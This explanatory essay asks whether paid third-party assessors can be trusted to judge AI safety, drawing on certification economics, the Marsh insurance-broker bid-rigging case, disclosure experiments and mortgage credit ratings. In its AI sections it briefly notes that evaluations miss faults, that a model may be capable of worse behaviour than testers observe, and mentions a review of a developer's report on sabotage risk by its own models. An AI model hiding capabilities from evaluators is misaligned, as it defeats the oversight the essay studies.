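# Can third-party assessors be trusted to judge the safety of AI systems?

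## How the way an assessor is paid can distort its verdict

A third-party assessor is an organisation that judges the risk of a product or company and is neither its maker nor its user. Examples include accounting firms that audit company accounts, laboratories that test electrical goods, agencies that rate bonds and groups that test AI models. Assessors exist because relying parties (the investors, customers, regulators and members of the public who act on a verdict) cannot observe safety for themselves. A hospital that buys an AI system can tell within a week whether it is convenient, but not how it will behave in a rare emergency. The seller knows more, but has the same reason to call the product safe whether or not it is.

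When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, careful makers suffer too. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, illustrates this with a simple model. Goods vary in quality from 0 to 1, every value is equally likely, and buyers learn the quality only after use. They therefore pay one half for everything, and the maker of a good worth 0.9 receives 0.4 less than its value. That maker would gladly pay somebody credible to vouch for the good's quality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect the same problem among the companies that develop AI systems, because responsible developers bear the cost of safety work while others can make similar claims for less. In their view, publishing everything would not solve this, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An outside assessor who inspects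 in private and reports in public avoids both problems.

In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepted that developers' internal assessors have better access to the relevant material and, at that time, more mature methods. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

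### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can or will do. For example, testers might record how far an unreleased model gets when asked to break into a practice computer network.

An audit checks a company's claims, controls or legal compliance against stated criteria. Suppose a developer claims that no employee can copy its most valuable model without a colleague's approval. An auditor would read the access logs, interview staff and report whether the claim is true.

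Certification ends in a statement, usually valid for a fixed period, that a product or company meets a standard. For example, a developer might obtain a certificate that its information security management meets the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, quotes the formal definition of certification as a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". According to a note to the same family of definitions, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such an assurance does not in itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

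Writers use these terms differently, and Brundage and colleagues count evaluation as one part of an audit. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds it odd that writers so often conflate the activities, and in a post on the forum LessWrong distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, generates facts when it measures a model's dangerous capabilities, but analyses evidence when it reviews the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, where the evidence came mostly from Anthropic. The difference matters for honesty because a rival can repeat a test and get a different result, whereas a judgement that the evidence looks adequate is much harder to refute.

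Brokers, who also give verdicts on risk, earn a commission when a deal closes. An insurance broker who advises a client against buying a policy therefore usually forgoes the income from it. An auditor collects the fee for this year's work even if the opinion is damning, but risks losing next year's engagement by being candid.

### Four questions about any assessor

People tend to use the word "independence" to cover four separate questions: who selects the assessor, who pays it, who checks its work, and who bears the loss if it is wrong. An assessor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

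People often confuse who selects an assessor with who pays it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing regimes in nine industries. They expect an auditor chosen by the audited company to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again, and one appointed by a public body to seek reappointment through the quality of its work. The audited company might pay in both cases. A 2000 submission to the SEC, the US securities regulator, cites the Cohen Commission, a 1978 inquiry by the accounting profession, for the view that complete independence is impossible in practice while the client both hires and pays the auditor.

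There is still a reasonable case for letting the seller pay. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares a market in which only sellers can buy certification with one in which only buyers can. When sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers can infer quality even from a missing certificate. When buyers pay, they order inspections only some of the time, so bad sellers sometimes get away with charging a high price. The certifier also profits from buyers' uncertainty, because uncertain buyers order more inspections, and it sets its fee accordingly. But the argument assumes that the certifier tells the truth. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out bribery and manipulation, so their result favours seller payment only where something else keeps the certifier honest.

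An assessor whose work nobody repeats can be wrong for years. Stein and colleagues' case studies record who audits the auditor as a separate item, and for cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, a public body does. If an assessor wrongly clears a dangerous product, the users suffer first, and the assessor suffers only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers penalize it.

### The honesty condition

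A simple inequality connects these questions to the assessor's incentives. Let g be the assessor's gain from a false favourable verdict, q the chance that somebody exposes the falsehood, and L the assessor's loss on exposure, including damages, fines and departing clients. Honesty pays when

g < q × L

that is, when the gain is smaller than the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Selection and payment mostly determine g, checking determines q, and the rules about who bears the loss determine L.

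If a client worth $2 million a year to an assessor will stay for five years after a favourable verdict but leave at once after an unfavourable one, the favourable verdict is worth $10 million, ignoring interest and the cost of the work. If exposure for a false verdict would cost the assessor $100 million and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is $5 million, so a false favourable verdict is more profitable than an honest unfavourable one. This reverses once the chance of exposure exceeds 10%. If the chance stays at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million, which is possible only if the firm has more than that to lose.

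If a regulator appoints the assessor for five years at a fixed fee, the client cannot dismiss it, and the assessor earns its $2 million a year whatever it reports. It then gains almost nothing from a false verdict, so even a 5% chance of exposure is enough to deter one. Some gain may remain, since the client can still offer consulting work or a job.

An assessor that charges nothing can still have a good deal to lose by being candid. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors of AI need a cooperative relationship with a developer to get access to its future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid awkward findings.

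### The argument from reputation

The usual defence of assessors paid by their clients is that they would lose an enormous amount if caught lying, because nobody would buy an assessment from an assessor they didn't believe. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, describes auditors, securities analysts and similar professionals as "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their reputations to vouch for information. In an interview with Multinational Monitor, *Accounting For Bad Accounting*, he recalled that it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than 1% of its revenue. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, had argued that large audit firms should be more trustworthy than small ones, because the fees from all their other clients act as a bond, which they forfeit if a lie told for one client comes to light.

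Strausz works the argument out exactly. In each period a new producer arrives with a good whose quality only the producer knows. The certifier can inspect it at a cost c and report honestly for a price p, or can offer the top grade, unseen, for a bribe. Buyers who catch the certifier in one lie never believe it again. In an honest market the producers with quality above 2p buy certificates, so the certifier expects to earn (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period. Uncertified goods sell for their average quality, which is p. A producer of poor goods therefore gets p without a certificate and 1 with a false top grade, and will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Because covert payments are clumsy, a bribe of that size is worth only λ(1 − p) to the certifier, where λ is at most 1. Strausz's condition for honesty, after some rearrangement, is

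λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

Here δ is what a dollar due next period is worth to the certifier today. The left side is the bribe and the right side is the value of all future honest business, so this is the honesty condition with q equal to 1. Suppose inspection is free, bribes keep their full value, and the price is 0.25. The certifier then stays honest only if next period's dollar is worth at least 86 cents to it today. If, unlike in Strausz, buyers discovered a lie only one time in twenty, the right side would shrink to a twentieth and the certifier would have to value that dollar at more than 99 cents.

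The model also explains why producers hire an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations for honesty. A certifier who serves ten producers risks losing the future business of all ten if it takes a bribe from one. If the ten sold their goods in turn and each relied on its own word, each would stay honest only if it valued a dollar next period at 96 cents or more today. A low fee also makes certification suspect, because a certifier who earns little on future work has little to lose by taking a bribe. Strausz finds that honesty can even require a fee higher than the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit.

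*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) is similarly favourable about credit ratings, concluding that in equilibrium reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. Other economists have found conditions under which reputation does not ensure this. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) shows that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products bring in much of its income, an agency with a good enough reputation is certain to inflate its ratings. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) finds that a monopolist certifier's profit rises with its reputation for accuracy only up to a point, because a very accurate certifier attracts high-quality sellers but can deter low-quality ones, who are also customers.

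The objection most relevant to AI comes from Hunt's *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009). An agency that has never rated a kind of product has no reputation for rating it, and so none to lose by rating it badly. Fear of damaging its reputation in older lines of business may still deter it, but not if the new line is large enough. Assessors of advanced AI are mostly young organisations in a young field, often with no older line of business. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so assessors also have few potential clients, and the kind Coffee describes, worth less than 1% of revenue, is hard to find.

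### What the condition leaves out

The inequality describes an assessor who knows the truth and calculates whether to tell it. Much distortion happens without that calculation. An auditor can come to judge a client's figures too favorably without noticing, and a client can collect several honest opinions and use only the most favorable one. Larger penalties for lying do little to prevent either problem.

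Often the assessor does not know the truth about a product, sometimes because the seller has hidden it. Stahl and Strausz mention Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German tester of consumer goods, which used to order its test items from the manufacturers. It began buying them from shops after it noticed that producers had manipulated the items they supplied. Assessors cannot buy unreleased AI models this way. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators get access only at the developer's discretion and typically have a few weeks or less. Model providers under heavy load have also swapped in weaker versions without telling the testers.

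If assessors can be wrong in good faith, holding them heavily liable for mistakes has a drawback. One commenter told NTIA that, to the extent that auditors could face liability for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would protect auditors, but many important questions about an AI system can't be answered with a yes or no.

### Why exposure may be unlikely for AI

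In Strausz's model, buyers always learn the truth. This is roughly true of everyday faults in AI products, since a popular system has many users, who soon find out what it gets wrong. Buyers are much less likely to learn the truth about the risk of catastrophic failure. A system with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster will usually go a decade without one, so buyers will usually not find out in that time if an assessor wrongly called it safe.

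The evidence may also come late. Buck expects the risks from current systems to look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. By then an assessor may have collected years of fees.

When something goes wrong, investigators may struggle to connect it to the assessor's verdict. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An assessor can therefore reply, often truthfully, that it examined a different system. It can also point to the limits of its methods, since evaluations often miss faults and a system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers observe. Outsiders can't easily tell a fault that the assessor concealed from one that it missed. Public reports often omit so much of the method that Brundage and colleagues consider independent verification nearly impossible.

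Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that a wrongly cleared system has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster while the verdict still matters to anyone, that investigators trace half of such disasters to the fault in question, and that in half of those cases they can show that the assessor knew. Then q, the chance that the assessor is caught, is 2.5%, and L, its loss if caught, would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh keeping the $10 million client. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. Probably none of the non-profits has $400 million to lose. A back-check, in which somebody independent repeats part of the assessment, can expose a false verdict before any disaster happens. If competent checkers repeated one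 assessment in five and reliably caught the false ones, q would be 20% from the start.

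## Insurance brokers and contingent commissions

A company that wants to insure a factory, or insure its directors against lawsuits, usually hires a broker to find a policy. The broker compares insurers' offers, recommends one, and owes the client a duty of loyalty. But the insurer that wins the business usually pays the broker, so the assessor is chosen by the client but paid by a company it assesses.

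### How a broker places a policy

J. David Cummins, a professor of insurance at the Wharton School, described to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, how a broker should ideally arrange insurance. The broker gathers facts about the client, such as the cover it needs and its past claims, and asks various insurers for bids. Each insurer estimates what the client's claims will cost and either quotes a premium or declines. The broker then helps the client compare the quotes. Once the client has chosen, the broker binds the policy, which puts the cover into effect.

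Insurers differ in financial strength, breadth of cover and readiness to pay claims as well as in price, so a broker may have good reason to recommend a more expensive quote. But the client cannot easily tell whether that advice is based on the insurer's quality or the broker's income.

Under a flat commission, a broker's income varies little with its advice. *Testimony of New York State Attorney General Eliot Spitzer* (2004) puts the customary rate at 10%, which the insurer pays out of the client's first premium. The broker earns $100,000 on a $1 million policy and $90,000 on a rival's $900,000 policy. This gives it a slight reason to prefer the more expensive policy, but the client can see both prices, and the extra $10,000 is not worth losing the client. Some clients pay their broker a direct fee instead, which can remove that incentive.

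A contingent commission is an extra payment from the insurer that depends on the volume, retention or profitability of the business the broker places with it. Suppose an insurer pays 2% of all the premiums a broker brings in during the year if they total at least $50 million. In December the broker has brought in $49.5 million, with one more $1 million policy to place. Any insurer would pay the ordinary $100,000 commission on that policy, but placing it with this insurer would also earn the broker a $1.01 million bonus. If the bonus depends on retention, the broker has a reason not to look for better offers when policies come up for renewal.

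Profit-based commissions usually depend on the loss ratio, which is the insurer's claims divided by its premiums. If an insurer pays a bonus only when claims on the broker's business stay below 60% of premiums, the broker gains by bringing in safe clients and warning the insurer about dangerous ones. But the broker also gains when clients with valid claims don't file them, and when clients overpay, since $600,000 of claims is 60% of $1 million in premiums but only 50% of $1.2 million.

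### The Marsh case

Marsh & McLennan and its rival Aon together held 54% of the global brokerage market in 2002, according to a market study that Spitzer cited. Marsh took in $845 million in contingent commissions in 2003. Cummins gives a similar figure, attributing about $800 million of Marsh's $1.5 billion net income in 2003 to these commissions. Marsh described the payments as compensation for services to insurers, but Spitzer said Marsh did little or nothing for the insurers and that the money was almost pure profit.

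Spitzer sued Marsh on 14 October 2004, alleging that it had steered clients towards the insurers that paid it best. He quoted internal messages as evidence. In one, which Out-Law News reproduced, a senior executive told colleagues to place the year's business with insurers that have sound finances and broad coverage "and pay us the most". Another executive wrote that the size of the contingent commissions would decide which insurers gained or lost business.

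Steering on its own is risky for a broker, because a client who sees several honest quotes will notice if the recommended one is poor value. The competing quotes work like a back-check, since several insurers price the same risk separately. Spitzer's more serious allegation was that Marsh had corrupted this check by choosing the winning insurer in advance and asking others for deliberately high bids. If the favoured insurer wanted $1 million for a policy that would have cost $900,000 in open competition, Marsh could show the client quotes of $1.1 million and $1.2 million from other insurers, and the client would think it had a bargain. The losing insurers cooperated because their turn to win would come. According to Insurance Journal's *Complete Text of N.Y. AG's Complaint Available Online* (2004), one insurance executive's notes recorded that Marsh had also threatened to "kill" the company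 if it did not reach the right number.

Many commercial insurance buyers already suspected a conflict of interest. In May 2004 the information firm Advisen surveyed risk managers at 330 organisations. Insurance Journal reported that 69% considered contingent commissions a conflict of interest, and fewer than 20% found their broker's disclosure of them entirely adequate. But clients could not read the messages between their broker and the insurers, and the insurers that supplied false quotes had their own reasons to keep quiet.

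The state could demand the documents. *In Spitzer's office, hours of drudgery, moments of 'gotcha!'* (Kelly, 2004) describes how Craig Winters, a law student working as an intern, found an e-mail in the subpoenaed papers in which a Marsh employee asked an insurer for a fake bid. By mid-November, two employees of the insurer AIG and one employee of its competitor ACE had pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

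Exposure was expensive for Marsh & McLennan. PLANSPONSOR's *Spitzer Takes On Contingent Commissions* (2004) reported that the company's shares fell by 24% on news of the suit, their biggest drop in at least 24 years. Under the New York Attorney General's *Agreement Between the Attorney General of the State of New York* (2005), signed that January, Marsh agreed to pay $850 million over four years to clients whose policies had earned it contingent commissions. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it apologised for "shameful" conduct by certain employees.

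The $850 million repayment was roughly what Marsh had received in contingent commissions in 2003 alone. Not all of those commissions came from bad advice, so the total overstates what Marsh gained from deceiving clients. Still, repayment alone would have done little to deter a broker that expected to go undetected for several years. The fall in the share price was probably the stronger deterrent, and it depended on an investigator finding written proof.

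### What the settlement changed

The settlement required Marsh to stop rigging bids and also barred it from accepting any payment that depended on volume, growth, retention or profitability, or on favours such as giving an insurer the last look at rivals' quotes. Marsh could still take a fee from the client, a percentage commission fixed when the client bought the policy, or both. In the honesty condition, this directly reduced the gain from a false recommendation, because two insurers that paid the same fixed rate were now worth about the same to the broker.

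Other clauses made a false recommendation easier to catch. Before binding a policy, Marsh had to show the client every quote it had sought or received and what it would earn from each, and get the client's written consent to any commission. New York's insurance superintendent would examine the firm every year for five years, at Marsh's expense.

Marsh had already announced that it would give up contingent commissions from January 2005, and Canadian Underwriter (2005) reported that other large brokers had also stopped accepting them. Aon settled for $190 million and Willis, a third large broker, for $50 million. But Spitzer did not call for an industry-wide ban, and said the payments might be appropriate in other parts of the industry. Cummins pointed out that nobody had shown the practice itself to be illegal, and that the companies that had renounced it "can always change their minds".

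### The case for contingent commissions

The most developed defence is *The Economics of Insurance Intermediaries*, a paper by Cummins and his Wharton colleague Neil Doherty. The American Insurance Association, a trade association of insurers, financed it. Insurers pay contingent commissions, so the funder had an interest in the answer, but the argument is serious and doesn't depend on who paid for it.

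It starts from a problem in auctions called the winner's curse. Suppose a warehouse's claims will average $100,000 a year, and five insurers' estimates range from $80,000 to $120,000. If each insurer quotes its own estimate, the one that guessed $80,000 wins the business and loses $20,000 a year on average. Insurers know this, so when they are unsure about a risk they add a margin or refuse to quote, and the client gets fewer offers, at higher prices.

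The broker could solve the problem, because it often knows more about the client than any insurer does. It may know that the sprinklers work, or that the warehouse nearly burned down last spring. But a broker on a flat commission earns more by making every client sound safe, so insurers have reason to doubt what it tells them. With a profit-based commission, the broker loses some of its income if it passes off a dangerous warehouse as safe and the warehouse burns. Insurers can then believe a favourable report and bid closer to $100,000.

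Careful clients gain the most from this, because they no longer have to pay an average price that subsidises the dangerous ones.

A related argument supports rewarding volume. In its *Statement on the Insurance Brokerage Scandal* (2004), the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of academics and other specialists sponsored by the American Enterprise Institute, argued that a broker's claims record is statistically more reliable when volume is larger. One fire can ruin the record of an honest broker with ten clients but has little effect on that of a broker with a thousand. Volume also spreads fixed costs and helps the broker negotiate better terms.

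Cummins and Doherty also thought brokers had little reason to abuse the payments. As Insurance Journal reported, they found contingent commissions made up only about 4% to 5% of brokers' revenue. Nearly all the rest came from ordinary commissions, which a broker keeps only as long as clients trust it, so placing a client badly to earn a contingent commission would make no economic sense. They accepted that insurers pass most of the cost on to policyholders through premiums, but argued that policyholders can get better-priced cover in return.

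The 4% to 5% figure is an average share of revenue, and it can understate how much contingent commissions influence brokers. Because they cost almost nothing to earn, they can be a much larger share of profit, as they were at Marsh. More importantly, the ordinary commission is often much the same whichever insurer wins, so it does little to influence the broker's choice. If two insurers each pay $100,000 for a policy and one adds $5,000, the broker earns $5,000 more by choosing that insurer. That is too little to risk losing the client if the client is likely to find out, but Marsh's clients could not see that the competing bids were false.

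Some evidence favours contingent commissions. Browne, Ju and Tu (2014), in *Broker Monitoring of Premium Adequacy*, studied American property and casualty insurers over the underwriting cycle, the industry's alternation between cheap and expensive cover. Prices fluctuated less at insurers that paid contingent commissions than at those that did not. Browne and colleagues argue that the payments encourage brokers to avoid insurers that charge too little and would later have to raise prices sharply or restrict cover. Steadier prices benefit clients that value stability. But insurers that pay contingent commissions may differ from the rest in other ways, and steady prices can still be high.

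The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, was more worried about claims. Its *CFA Study Finds Controversial Contingency Payments Widely Used* (2005) covers home and car insurance, where most sellers are agents of the insurer rather than brokers for the buyer. Among the 20 largest home and car insurers, the five that paid the most in contingent commissions in 2003 paid 1.67% to 2.31% of premiums. J. Robert Hunter, the federation's director of insurance, warned that profit-based payments could tempt agents to delay claims or discourage customers from making them. The federation showed that the payments were common, but did not measure how often agents did this. It also found that several of the largest insurers, including State Farm and GEICO, paid no contingent commissions. Those insurers sold directly or through their own agents, so their success shows that the industry can sell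 standard policies without such payments, but it is weaker evidence about unusual commercial risks, where a broker's private knowledge matters more.

The defence therefore shows only that a profit-based commission makes the broker honest towards the insurer. If the broker hides a danger, the resulting claims eventually reduce its pay, and nobody has to prove intent. The client has no similar record to check, because it can't see the policy that a more loyal broker would have found. If the broker talks the client out of a claim, the loss ratio improves, which can raise the broker's commission.

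When a client is safe, a broker who reports honestly to the insurer also helps the client, because the report leads to a lower premium. The client's and insurer's interests conflict when the client is riskier than it looks, when a cheaper insurer pays the broker no bonus, and after an accident. In those cases, a profit-based commission rewards the broker for serving the insurer.

### Whether disclosure protects the client

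The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee accepted that contingent commissions create a conflict of interest and favoured some additional mandatory disclosure as the remedy. Disclosure is cheaper than a ban and keeps whatever benefits the payments bring. But it rests on the assumptions that clients know how far to discount the advice and that advisers don't change their behaviour in response. Researchers have tested both.

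One of the best tests comes from life insurance in India. Bad financial advice is usually hard to identify, but *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) studies a case where it is fairly clear. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during the term. Whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings, and in India they were very poor value. A 35-year-old man could pay about 25,200 rupees a year for 16 years for a popular endowment policy that would be worth 878,000 rupees after 25 years. If he instead bought term cover for about 2,800 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, he would have about 1,322,000 rupees after 25 years, and his family would receive more if he died at any point before then.

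The agent would earn less from the term policy, though. At one Indian bank that sold MetLife policies, first-year commissions could reach 35% of the premium on whole life policies and 25% on term policies. At those rates, the agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the endowment policy above and 700 on the term policy.

Anagol and colleagues trained mystery shoppers to memorise scripts and visit insurance agents. Across the 557 visits in the main experiment, they randomly varied what the shopper needed and which product the shopper had heard was good. Term insurance was suitable for shoppers who wanted affordable protection for a family, but only 5% of agents recommended it alone to these shoppers, while 74% recommended only whole life.

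Competition improved the advice a little. Among shoppers who needed term insurance but had heard that whole life was good, 19% received a recommendation that included term insurance if they said the tip came from a rival agent, compared with 9% if they said it came from a friend. Public ownership did not improve the advice, since agents for government-owned insurers were less likely than others to recommend term insurance.

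The experiment did not vary the commissions, so it can't show how much of the bad advice they caused. Agents also tended to agree with customers' mistaken beliefs, even when correcting them would have earned the agents more. Anagol and colleagues (2017) added a survey of agents to the published version of the study, and they discuss agents' limited knowledge of the products as a further cause.

A change in the law allowed Anagol and colleagues to test disclosure. From 1 July 2010 agents had to reveal their commission on unit-linked policies, a kind of whole life policy that invests the savings in shares. They already had to reveal the total charges, so the new information was about the agent's own interest. The researchers compared 149 visits before the change with 108 after it. The share of agents who recommended a unit-linked policy fell from 83% to 56%, but the share who recommended ordinary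 whole life policies, which paid high commissions that agents did not have to reveal, rose from 15% to 43%. Almost nobody recommended term insurance in either period, so disclosure changed what agents recommended without improving the advice. The later visits included more agents from the state-owned insurer, but the fall in unit-linked recommendations was still sizeable after the researchers adjusted for this.

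Disclosure can also make advice more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports an experiment that Cain ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in which 147 students played either estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw from a distance for about ten seconds, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and sent each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high.

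The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained when estimators guessed accurately suggested $16.48. Those who gained when estimators guessed high suggested $20.16 if the estimators did not know about this conflict of interest, and $24.16 if they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who did not know.

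Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The coin-jar experiment was a flawed test because people without a conflict guessed too low, so some exaggeration brought the advice closer to the truth. A second experiment used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, and disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

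People may even follow advice more often because they know the adviser will profit. In another experiment in the same review, participants chose between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other, and some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse one. Of the participants whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, 52% took it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81% when the adviser did. After disclosure, participants trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable implying, by rejecting it, that the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when participants could choose in private, or when they learned of the conflict from an outside source without the adviser's knowledge.

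Later work has complicated these findings. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah finds that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers believe their profession puts clients first, and increase it where they believe everyone looks after themselves. When Sah repeated the house-price experiment, disclosure again made advice more biased, but it had little or no apparent effect on the people being advised. The evidence that disclosure can corrupt advisers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves clients worse off. This doesn't show that disclosure protects clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

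Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and a corporate risk manager who buys insurance every year should do better. The form of the disclosure also matters. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice properly only when they received it together with unbiased advice, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was slanted. The Marsh settlement met part of this standard by requiring the broker to list every quote beside what it would earn from each. This also prevented the broker from steering clients to products with hidden commissions, as the Indian agents had. But the settlement did not provide an unbiased adviser, so clients who wanted one still had to find and pay for their own.

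## Credit rating agencies and mortgage securities

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, express it as a grade, which in S&P's notation runs from AAA for the safest bonds to D for bonds in default. Investors call anything below BBB− junk. Ratings save investors from studying thousands of bonds themselves, and regulators rely on ratings too. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the capital banks and insurers must hold against a bond depends on its rating, and that many investors are not allowed to own junk at all.

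The issuer of a bond (the company or bank that sold it) chose the agency that rated it and paid for the rating. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays. Investors who relied on the rating had no say in the choice of agency, whereas Marsh's clients had at least chosen their own broker.

### Why agencies began to charge issuers

Investors were the first buyers of credit ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railroad bonds. No regulation depended on these grades, and public information explained most of them, but investors evidently still found them useful. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) find that a bond's yield rose when Moody graded it lower than its market price implied.

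Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. An investor who had paid for a rating could now copy it for others, who then didn't need to subscribe. An issuer doesn't mind copying, since a good rating lowers its borrowing costs more if every investor sees it. Charging issuers therefore solved the copying problem and made ratings free to the public. Agencies also consider confidential information from a company only when the company pays them.

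### How agencies rated a mortgage security

To create a residential mortgage-backed security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It divided these claims into tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. If the loans were worth $100 million and the top tranche $80 million, the lower tranches took the first $20 million of losses before investors in the top tranche lost anything. Investors accepted less interest on a AAA tranche than on the others, so the bank wanted to make the AAA tranche as large as possible.

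A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) works the same way, but its pool consists of bonds, company loans or tranches of other securities. Many CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities, so a bank could turn the riskier tranches of several mortgage pools into a new security that was mostly rated AAA.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how an agency rated a CDO. The agency simulated defaults in the pool of assets thousands of times to find a level of loss that the pool was very unlikely to exceed. For a AAA rating over seven years, Fitch accepted a 0.08% chance of exceeding that level. If the level was 30% of the pool, the model supported a AAA tranche of up to 70%. The bank also ran its own cash-flow simulations to show that the tranche could withstand losses of that size.

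The ratings depended heavily on how likely the agency thought loans were to default together. For example, a pool might hold 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and losing all its value. If the defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 loans default is about 0.08%, so a AAA tranche could make up 80% of the pool. If either all the loans default or none do, that chance is 10%, and no part of the pool deserves a AAA rating. A national fall in house prices makes mortgages more likely to default together.

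The bank could do much of this work in advance, because the agencies gave away their rating software. It also had considerable bargaining power. Griffin and Tang report that if the bank and the agency could not agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and might use another agency's rating.

### The scale of the failure

Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the agencies downgraded many of these securities. In a summary of its findings, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), the subcommittee reported that over 90% of the AAA ratings given to mortgage securities in those two years were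 later cut to junk. The downgrades included all 75 AAA securities issued in 2006 from the loans of Long Beach, the subprime lender of the bank Washington Mutual.

CDOs did comparable damage. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample of CDOs were still in place. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), attribute 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to CDOs built from asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities. By October 2008 these CDOs had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

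The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. It noted that Moody's had given thousands of mortgage-related securities its AAA rating, which only six private-sector American companies held. The Senate subcommittee called the mass downgrades of July 2007 the most immediate cause of the crisis.

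A AAA grade is supposed to mean that a fall to junk is extremely unlikely, so the agencies had either badly misjudged the risk or known the grades were too high. Researchers have tried to separate the possible causes. A downgrade is still only a later opinion from the same agency, and a security that falls to junk may repay much of what it owes.

### The effect of who pays

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses S&P's switch to charging issuers as a natural experiment to isolate the effect of who pays. It studies corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both S&P and Moody's rated. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings of the same bonds show how changes in the economy or in bond quality would have affected S&P's ratings without the switch.

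S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch in July 1974, then rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

The increase alone can't show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too strict while investors paid, or it may have learned reassuring facts once issuers became its clients. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, but better information would not obviously do so.

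Later evidence on client relationships also suggests that agencies were not simply better informed. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) finds that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than would be expected from their ratings.

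These effects are modest, however. Raising a rating by a fifth of a category would not turn junk into AAA, so payment alone can't explain the mortgage ratings.

### The effect of discretion

Agencies had more room for leniency when they rated CDOs, because a committee could depart from the model's result. Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the results of the agency's model, so they could compare the AAA tranche the model supported with the one the agency approved.

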